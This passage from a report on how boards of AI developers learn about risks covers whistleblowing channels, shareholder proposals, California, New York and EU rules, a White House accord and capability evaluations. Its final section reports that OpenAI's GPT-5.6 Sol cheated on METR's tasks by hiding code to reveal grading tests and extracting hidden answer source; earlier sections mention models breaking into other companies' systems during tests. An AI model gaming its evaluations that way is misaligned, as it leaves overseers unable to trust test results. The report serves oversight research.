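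There also seems to be no public example of anyone using Anthropic's procedure. It may work discreetly, staff may not trust it, or Anthropic may rarely break its own rules. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September 2026, warned the public, but he was worried about the direction of AI as a whole, and the procedure was designed for reporting breaches of one company's policy.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they took their concerns to directors, and both later lost their jobs. There is no public sign that any director examined either dismissal. An employee deciding whether to write to a director will probably care more about whether directors examine such dismissals than about who leaked information. California now requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and to update directors on the reports every quarter, but those updates are not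 public. Either company could publish how many reports its directors received in a year, how many reached them without going through an executive, and how many of the employees who gave their names still worked there a year later.

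## Shareholder demands for AI oversight by the boards of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Since 2023, shareholders have repeatedly filed proposals asking the boards of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon who oversees AI and how. Shareholders can question a board in public at little risk, whereas an engineer who writes to a director may be risking a job. Directors of these companies are also responsible for advertising, cloud computing or warehouses, which limits their time for AI. Shareholders have voted down all of these proposals, but the campaigns have revealed details of what directors are entitled to see.

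### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a US listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement describing the directors, their pay and the items up for a vote. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, lets shareholders add proposals of up to 500 words if they have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The board prints its reply next to the proposal.

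The company can exclude a proposal if, for instance, it concerns ordinary business or the company already does what it asks. The company can also exclude a proposal if its subject last won less than 5% of the vote and shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years. The threshold rises to 15% if they have voted twice and 25% after that. A shareholder can still present an excluded proposal from the floor, but most votes arrive before the meeting. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 8,959 votes for one floor proposal and 12.8 billion against.

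These proposals are nearly always worded as requests, because a company could exclude one that gave directors orders and so intruded on the board's legal powers. Directors could refuse even a request that won 90% of the vote.

### What Alphabet's directors can ask for

Alphabet has the fullest public record. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) says that the whole board, which met eight times in 2025, oversees AI strategy and risk. In October 2025 the board also created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which takes up AI-related risks "as needed". The committee's three independent members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up the Audit Committee. Neither committee's charter mentions AI.

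The new committee has strong formal powers. The charter in Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* gives it full access to the company's "books, records, facilities, and employees", whereas a director's right under section 220(d) covers only records. The committee can call any employee to a meeting, and it can hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense without asking management. Three directors could use these powers to read every evaluation report on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and question the people who wrote them.

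It is less clear what management tells the committee without being asked. Under the charter, the committee receives management's reports "as necessary or appropriate", although the proxy statement describes "regular updates". The committee must meet at least four times a year and met once in 2025, after its late start. Its private sessions are with senior executives, including, as appropriate, the chief legal officer, Kent Walker. Walker oversees the teams working on responsible AI development, as well as legal affairs, risk and compliance, and co-chairs Google's internal Trust & Compliance Council. Directors will therefore get much of their information about how well Google manages AI risk from the executive responsible for managing it.

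Alphabet's directors have a much better system for checking the accounts than for overseeing risk. According to Alphabet's *Audit Committee*, the outside auditors report directly to that committee and meet it without management present. Its chair meets the head of internal audit every quarter, and relevant staff complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones, must reach the committee. The risk committee's charter has no equivalent provisions. It lets managers responsible for risk contact the committee at any time but does not give the engineers who test models the same access.

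### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft has gone further than Alphabet in assigning AI oversight to a board committee. Microsoft said in 2024 that its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI, and that an internal Responsible AI Council, led by its president and its chief technology officer, coordinates the work among managers. Microsoft and OpenAI also shared the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft bypassed in its 2022 test in India.

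Meta reorganised its board's committees in 2025. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026) describes an audit and privacy committee and a new risk and strategy committee, which Meta says will improve oversight. Meta also discussed AI, among other subjects, with more than 50 shareholders together holding 40% of its stock. Amazon's board committees cover areas including risk management, security and sustainability, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy filing summary*. The committee structures indicate which directors might receive a paper on AI, but not what it would contain.

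### What shareholders asked for

Several of the filers belong to investor networks that campaign on human rights, such as the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. The Canadian group SHARE led the 2026 proposal at Alphabet on behalf of a church pension plan. Three Alphabet proposals dealt with the board's own arrangements:

| Meeting | Proponent | Request | Board's reply | Votes for |
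|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Investors in ICCR's network | A separate board committee on risk, citing AI, privacy and other concerns | Opposed | 8.40% |
| 2024 | Investors in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' network | Make the audit committee responsible for AI and for seeing that management fully implements the company's AI Principles | Opposed | Rejected |
| 2026 | SHARE, for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada, with other investors | Write oversight of responsible AI, and its risks to human rights, into the Audit Committee's charter | The whole board already oversees AI, with expert directors and specialised committees | 3.73% |

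The first row comes from ICCR (2023) and the second from Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024). The 2026 figure is from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis published by a company that sells data from securities filings.

That analysis credits the 2026 proposal with influencing Alphabet, because the company cited its new risk committee in reply. But the committee dates from October 2025, and the proposal criticizes charter changes made that same month, so the proposal was probably written after the committee was formed. The 2023 proposal is more likely to have had an influence, since it asked for much the same committee, though nothing shows that Alphabet was responding to it.

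At Amazon's 2025 meeting, shareholders asked for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights. The board opposed the proposal and it fell short of a majority, GeekWire reported. For the 2026 meeting, the workers' group United for Respect (2026) wrote a floor resolution to create an AI advisory council made up mostly of hourly warehouse staff and other frontline workers. The council could tell directors how AI scheduling or discipline works in practice, which executives may not know, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether a model can attack a computer network.

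Other proposals asked for reports on narrower risks.

| Meeting | Subject | Votes for |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2026 | Yearly report on risks from improper use of outside data in AI | 12.21% (12.31% in 2025) |
| Alphabet 2026 | Outside assessment of how to limit AI misinformation | 9.26% |
| Meta 2026 | Oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% (9.93% at an earlier meeting) |
| Meta 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% |
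| Microsoft, December 2025 | Three proposals: AI data use, AI for oil and gas, ethics of training data | Each less than a quarter |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Three proposals on AI's risks to the business | Rejected |

CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* gives the 2026 Meta results, and PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* gives the earlier one. Microsoft scheduled its 2026 meeting for 8 December, so its latest published vote count is from 5 December 2025. Shareholders considered six outside proposals that day, which Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp* lists. GeekWire reported that two on human rights won more than a quarter of the vote, far more than any of the others. A year earlier, Microsoft's board had opposed three AI proposals, saying it already had programmes and safeguards, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's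 risks to its business*.

Shareholders seem more willing to ask for a report than for a change to the board. At Alphabet in 2026, the data proposal won more than three times the support of the charter proposal. The data proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, so its supporters probably weren't just the funds that usually campaign on human rights. The charter proposal was also awkward because it asked for AI to be added to the Audit Committee's charter when Alphabet had just set up a different committee for risk.

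### The count without the founders

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google and sit on the board, hold most of the Class B shares and 52.7% of all votes, so no shareholder proposal can pass if they both vote against it.

The two men hold 389,051,160 and 358,939,978 Class B shares, a total of 747,991,138 shares and about 7,480 million votes. Alphabet does not publish how they voted. The count below, in millions of votes, assumes that they cast all their votes against the 2026 charter proposal, as the board recommended.

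| | For | Against | Abstained | Total | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 461 | 11,863 | 46 | 12,370 | 3.7% |
| Founders' votes removed | 461 | 4,383 | 46 | 4,890 | 9.4% |

The analysis of Alphabet's meeting puts support at 11.5% because it excludes all Class B shares, including those of other insiders such as the director John Doerr. On either count, about nine in ten of the remaining votes did not support the proposal, so the founders did not decide the result. They did decide the vote on a proposal to give every share one vote, which won 31.1%, or about 79% after the same subtraction.

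Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is stronger still, because he is also the chief executive. He has 3,418,879,127 votes, about 61% of the total, and everyone else has roughly 2.19 billion. If every shareholder had voted, the 10.2% support for the AI data proposal would have been about 570 million votes, or 26% of the votes Zuckerberg does not hold, assuming he opposed it. The true share was probably higher, since some shareholders never vote. If 85% of the other votes had been cast, it would have been 29%.

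Founder control also affects how directors can respond to bad news. At Alphabet, Page and Brin together hold enough votes to remove a director. But they no longer run the company, and as directors they can inspect its records, so they might be best placed to challenge its managers. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg runs the company and can also replace the directors who judge his reports.

### Do existing committees suffice?

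The proponents' main argument in 2026 was that Alphabet had weakened its board oversight. Its audit committee had overseen civil and human rights since 2020, but the October 2025 changes removed that responsibility from the committee's charter just as the company was increasing its spending on AI. SHARE (2026) said that the board had "eliminated clear accountability" for AI's growing risks. Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had all assigned some part of AI oversight to a committee, and the proponents wanted Alphabet to do the same. According to a letter published by ICCR (2026), the board's reply was the first time since the changes that Alphabet had clarified who oversaw the development and deployment of AI. If so, investors had gone about half a year without knowing, and the proposal got them an answer even though it was voted down.

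The Blue Bell ruling gives the proponents some support. Food safety had no committee and no regular place on the agenda of Blue Bell's board, and naming AI in a charter would give it a committee and probably a regular place on the agenda. *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*, a Bloomberg Law commentary that draws on its writer's experience of a separate risk committee, argues that such a committee also helps because compliance gets a proper hearing when it does not have to compete with finance for time.

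Alphabet's board replied that AI affects privacy, competition, child safety, staffing and much else, so broad charters let its committees address a risk wherever it appears. It also argued that having all ten directors oversee AI makes accountability clear. This argument has some merit, since an AI committee would make the other directors rely more on summaries and could encourage them to stop paying attention.

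But the board's evidence is mostly about strategy. The board says that all its directors regularly and extensively discuss AI strategy together, which could mean data centres, products and competitors. It does not say how often, or in what form, they see the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Alphabet (2024), an earlier proxy statement, said that regular reports from management and the audit committee had kept the board "deeply involved", but did not describe their contents.

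The board's claim to technical expertise is also less reassuring than it sounds. The reply singles out the co-founders and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, none of whom counts as independent. The chair, John Hennessy, is a distinguished computer scientist, and Frances Arnold is a Caltech professor of chemical engineering, but neither sits on the risk committee. Either could attend its meetings, which are open to all directors.

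None of the proposals calls for the steps that would most improve what directors know, which are for the risk committee to receive full evaluation reports, meet the testers without executives present, and hire someone who can check the tests. Alphabet's committee could do all of this under its existing charter without a shareholder vote. If shareholders asked in a proposal whether the committee had ever done so, Alphabet would find it harder to respond by describing the committee's structure.

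### Proposals that never reached a vote

Companies can now leave such proposals off the ballot more easily. In February 2025 the SEC's staff withdrew guidance that had protected many proposals on broad social issues, and returned to asking how much an issue mattered to the particular company. A company that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask the staff for a letter saying that they would not object, and it usually printed the proposal if they refused. In November 2025 the staff announced that, until the end of September 2026, they would give no view on most exclusions. A company still had to notify the SEC, but a shareholder who wanted to challenge an exclusion would usually have to sue.

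The one exception was the argument that a proposal is improper under state law. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested a month earlier that Delaware law might not entitle shareholders to make advisory proposals. If the courts agreed, companies incorporated in Delaware could exclude nearly all the proposals in the two tables above.

Amazon excluded nine of the thirteen proposals it received for its 2026 meeting, according to Quartr. Quartr's summary says this followed "SEC review", although SEC staff were reviewing very few exclusions that season. An investor network's database lists another Amazon proposal as omitted. That proposal, whose text appears in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, asked for a public report on whether Amazon's AI sales matched its own policy on responsible AI.

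Some investors responded by opposing Patricia Stonesifer, an Amazon director since 1997. Their letter, quoted in PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, blamed the omissions on the nominating and governance committee, of which she was the longest-serving member. Shareholders approved all the company's own proposals at the meeting. Unlike a request for a report, a campaign like this at least puts pressure on someone who can demand to see records.

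Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement included ten shareholder proposals. The charter proposal received 3.7% of the vote, below even the lowest threshold for resubmission, so the company could exclude a similar one for about three years. The analysis of the meeting predicts that the AI data proposal will return in 2027, but shareholders have now voted on it twice, and its 12.2% is below the 15% needed for resubmission.

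### The tests at Google and Meta

During tests in 2026, models made by Google and by Meta entered other companies' computer systems. Directors would need to hear about such an event quickly, because it raises doubts about the company's control of its own tests and about what the model can do. The two companies' 2026 proxy statements do not show whether the directors were told, because both came out before the tests, Meta's on 16 April and Alphabet's on 24 April. The next proxy statements, due in the spring of 2027, will be the first in which either board could describe what it heard.

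Alphabet's rules do not make clear which directors should have received the news. The full board oversees cybersecurity, the risk committee legal and operational risks, and the audit committee the reliability of the company's infrastructure. The risk committee's charter excludes anything that the board or another committee oversees directly. But a call to Ferguson, who chairs both committees, would have reached the right people. The company's lawyers would have had good reason to make that call, because breaking into another company's systems can lead to lawsuits or prosecution. So directors may well have heard about the legal exposure without learning much about why the test went wrong.

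Alphabet's stockholders could try to find out by asking for the risk committee's minutes and the papers it received, which are among the records section 220 allows them. The committee's charter requires it to keep minutes of every meeting. If the minutes from after the tests did not mention the tests, Alphabet's directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's were over listeria.

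## What laws and agreements since 2025 require boards to be told

Alphabet's managers largely decide how soon, and in how much detail, to tell directors that a model has broken into another company's systems. Governments can limit that discretion. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted or begun to enforce rules for developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026, six companies also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House.

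Laws and agreements can require a company to set up governance arrangements, such as a committee or a written safety policy, to report to its directors, or to let outsiders check its work. Lawmakers have mostly required governance arrangements and reports to the state. Only one American AI law described here clearly requires a developer to give its directors specific documents.

### California's SB 53

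Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, then convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Senator Wiener's office listed Cuéllar, who became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026, as one of the group's leaders. Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

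GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text of the law, which requires each large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, reviews test results before a launch and uses internal governance to make sure all this happens. The framework need not mention the board, but the developer must follow whatever it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework promises to show every launch decision to a board committee, that promise is legally enforceable, but a company can limit its obligations by promising less. The penalty for each violation is also small, at most 0.2% of the lowest revenue that brings a company under the rule.

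Several other duties send information out of the company:

- Before or at each launch, a large developer publishes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and discloses how far outside evaluators took part.
- It reports a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
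- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it sends the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

Under SB 53, California's emergency officials receive a regular account of a company's internal risks, but the law doesn't guarantee the company's own directors the same. The incident rule is also narrow. An incident generally has to kill or injure someone, cause catastrophic harm (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), or involve a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. A model that broke into another company's systems during a test and hurt nobody might not qualify.

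An earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and instead requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

### The clause that reaches directors

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. The section requires a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules for developers. The developer must update the employee monthly on the investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

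On a plain reading, directors must receive the disclosures themselves, not just a summary. No executive decides which cases are substantial, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does so under the company's own procedure. An engineer's account of a bad test result could reach directors in the engineer's own words.

If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share the report does not apply to that person, though the exception does not forbid showing it to them. The exception also helps only if the employee names somebody. A complaint that names no one, such as one saying a model is far more dangerous than its launch paper suggested, goes to all the officers, including those who approved the paper, so an employee on a small team might hesitate to send it.

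The channel is also open only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most evaluators but may leave out an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work. Quarterly updates are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. Under the quarterly rule, a complaint filed between the announcement and the release could lawfully have reached the directors only after the launch.

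Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company complies. The act's $1 million penalties apply to its rules on frameworks and incidents, not to its rules on staff. An employee can sue over a violation of the staff rules, but someone who receives monthly updates on an investigation may never find out whether any director read the complaint.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that staff need protection because the models are complex and opaque and there is little oversight. The law protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them or a colleague with authority to investigate. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals of October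 2026, if the researchers had reported a danger the law covers to one of these people or authorities.

That list does not name directors. A court might decide that a director has authority over every employee, but Delaware law gives that authority to the board as a whole. The argument is even harder to make for Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the board of OpenAI's parent. Until a court settles this, an engineer who writes privately to a director has a less certain claim to protection than one who writes to the attorney general.

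### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These obligations do not mention a board committee. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety and security chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

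*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out who should be responsible for risk. It refers to a company's "management body", whose supervisory and executive functions correspond roughly to the board and top executives of an American company. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the Code places responsibility at five levels. The highest level is either the directors who supervise the executives or a separate independent body.

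A large company can satisfy this part of the Code with the following arrangement:

1. A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
2. Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
3. At least one other executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors that work.
4. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the whole system is adequate, with help from outside where appropriate.

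The fourth step requires somebody other than the people building the models to tell the board whether the company's risk management works. This duty to report to directors is looser than California's. The Code does not say how often the reports should be made or what the committee should read. The company must also give everyone in the arrangement suitable resources, including access to information, and a committee could cite this requirement if executives refused it a document. But the company can give the oversight role to an independent council outside the board, whose members would not have a director's right to inspect records.

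The Code requires more disclosure to outsiders than to directors. By launch, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining its risk assessment, with a few random samples of what the model was asked and how it answered in each relevant test. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. For the hypothetical model that succeeded at 31 of 100 practice break-ins, AI Office officials could read some of the attempts, but the Code would not entitle the directors to do the same. The directors could still ask for the Model Report under section 220(d), and they would know it exists because the Code requires one.

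Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code by August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties for boards. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the AI Act, but it may prove compliance in another way, without assigning the subject to a board committee.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers. It can demand documents, test models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because the fines are for breaking the Act rather than the Code, a signatory that let its risk committee lapse would mainly lose its easiest way of proving compliance.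 The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading answers, so executives have a strong reason to check what they tell it, and directors would do well to ask for the same answers.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it allows them only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state after establishing that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reports go to the state, so directors benefit only indirectly. The deadline forces executives to establish the facts quickly, and they would find it awkward to tell the regulator before their own board.

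Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits from 2028. California left audits out of its law, though an earlier bill would have required them from 2030. Directors can learn things from an audit that management would not tell them, but much depends on who hires the auditor, whether the auditor tests models or only reads the company's procedures, and whether the board receives the full report.

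In October 2026, California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A board choosing an auditor could use these laws to rule out the least qualified. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would combine internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, but it was still a bill when the firm described it.

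### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology leaders signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

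The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal team and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

On paper, the accord is better for directors than SB 53, because the committee is supposed to hear from someone management does not employ. Nobody can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and sets no technical standards for auditors.

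CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December officials met the signatories and the White House announced dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
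| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

These dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before the first meeting of the committee meant to oversee the auditor, so management may choose the firm and agree the terms. By contrast, US law has made the audit committee of a listed company responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing its financial auditor since 2002. The committee's first task under the Accord is to review compliance with the Accord, not to find out what the company's models can do.

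Most of the signatories have a committee that could take on the work, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee. The Accord's value will depend on how independent these committees are in practice. At Meta, Zuckerberg signed the Accord, and he has enough votes to replace every director on the committee that is supposed to check his compliance.

OpenAI has published the most about its next steps. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this work supports its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi accepts that this is plausible but argues that the work falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. It is unclear how the results will reach the board.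 Goodfire, one of the four, is to help OpenAI debug its training runs, and the "primary audience" for its findings is OpenAI's researchers. That may make the models safer, but it is not the independent report to directors that the Accord describes.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), three of them were already planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Crowell & Moring warned that such cooperation could raise antitrust problems.

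Several audit firms have criticised or explained the Accord, and all have a commercial interest in the subject. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose company provides accredited assurance, described a "giant loophole" in discussing who audits the AI auditors. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that proper rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written for the accounting firm EY, advised boards to oversee AI more actively. The auditors may still be right, because if a company can choose any auditor and no standard defines a good audit, the firm that charges least and asks the fewest questions has an advantage.

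### What banks have to do

The United States already has detailed rules on how the board of a risky company must inform itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banking groups to have risk committees, and the Federal Reserve set out the details in Regulation YY. The rule applies to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets.

| | SB 53 | EU Code | White House Accord | US bank rule |
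|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board body | None required | A board committee or another independent body | An independent board committee | A risk committee with no other job and an independent chair |
| What it must receive | Staff disclosures and the company's responses (these go to all directors) | Assurance that risk management is adequate | Reports from the internal team and the outside auditor | Reports from the chief risk officer |
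| How often | At least quarterly | Not fixed | Not fixed after the first meeting | At least quarterly |
| Expertise on the board | None required | None specified | None required | At least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm |
| Legal force | State law | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with EU law | Voluntary | Federal regulation |

A bank's chief risk officer must also have experience of managing such risks and report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. If the chief executive leaves a warning out of the board's papers, the risk officer can take it to the committee without breaking the chain of command. No law gives OpenAI's head of preparedness or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer the same position.

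An AI version of the rule would need at least one director who has run or closely reviewed tests for dangerous abilities. Kolter and Christiano would probably qualify. Alphabet's risk committee would have more trouble meeting the requirement. Ferguson is a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Chávez and Washington are former chief financial officers, so they seem better prepared to oversee a bank than to question an evaluation report, although Chávez also trained in computer science.

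Even the bank rule gives weak protection if the board receives poor reports. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it failed in March 2023, but it had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks. A bank's losses are far easier to measure than a model's abilities. No AI rule described here requires a developer to give directors its evaluators' full reports, or to let them question the evaluators without executives in the room.

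### Better oversight or more paperwork?

Supporters of mandatory reports think they make companies more accountable. Wiener's office argued that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments into law and put all developers on the same footing, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage to careless ones. AI companies were divided on this. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic supported SB 53 early on, although it would have preferred a consistent federal approach.

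Laws that require reports to a regulator also help directors. If a company must file an incident report within 72 hours, its directors know that the report should exist and can ask to see it. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, so lawyers have a reason to check the figures that executives repeat. If a stockholder later brings a Caremark claim, a specific legal duty also makes it harder for directors to argue that a safety problem was ordinary business risk.

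Critics reply that a company can meet all these duties without its directors learning much. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. It also questioned whether a law built on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. The developer sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and writes the summary. A report that the model scored 31% against a limit of 50% would meet SB 53's requirement to summarise results even if it left out the evaluators' doubts about the score. An audit might not reveal those doubts either, if the auditor checks only that the company followed its procedure. Blue Bell's directors heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well" in a year when the company kept finding listeria.

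More documents also take more of directors' time. Alphabet's risk committee, for example, needs to meet only four times a year. If it spends one of those meetings confirming that the company has a framework, an auditor and a process for internal controls, it has less time to ask what happened in the tests.

The critics are mostly right about frameworks and compliance reviews, which management can draft to suit itself. Their objection is weaker for incident reports and staff disclosures, because management does not choose when a model misbehaves or what a worried engineer writes. California's quarterly clause puts very little burden on a company and lets complaints reach the board without going through the people who would otherwise summarise them. Lawmakers could extend it with little added burden by requiring that evaluators' full reports go to a board committee and executives at the same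 time.

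## When developers' own tests understate their models

If a law sent evaluators' full reports to a board committee, its members would know everything management knew about a model, but they could still be wrong about it. Like Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX software, a test of an AI model depends on the assumptions that the testers tried hard enough, that the model did its best, and that the company has not since built a stronger one. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators found that each assumption was false in some cases.

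### Too little effort, and tasks too short

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how it tracks their ability to attack computer systems. AISI gives each model a set of hacking tasks and works out how long human experts need for each task. Experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI uses estimates for the rest. From the model's successes and failures, AISI calculates a time horizon, which is how long experts need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

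In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second, so a board that planned its security spending on the November figure would have had to redo its plan three months later.

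The trend is uncertain because AISI fitted it to a small number of models and had only six tasks of eight hours or more. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's tests of software work imply a similar rate. AISI did not know whether the two newest models were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

The horizons are also too low, as AISI acknowledges. It limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) per task and gives it only simple supporting software. In longer simulated attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still have improved with more. The limits make sense for comparing models over time, but a director also needs to know what a model could do for an attacker with a large budget, which the capped score does not show.

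Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the cap. Once a model passes everything, the test can only show a minimum. METR had the same trouble with Claude Opus 4.6, which it estimated could complete 12-hour tasks half the time. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

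METR has since added harder tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### One model, three scores

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to test, along with the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. This is the time a human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), not how long the model can keep running.

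Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but this time it also calculated results with them excluded and with them counted as successes.

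| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | How a board paper might put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | "About a day and a half of expert work, on a par with Claude Opus 4.6" |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | "Nearly two working weeks, well ahead of earlier models" |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | "Nearly seven working weeks" |

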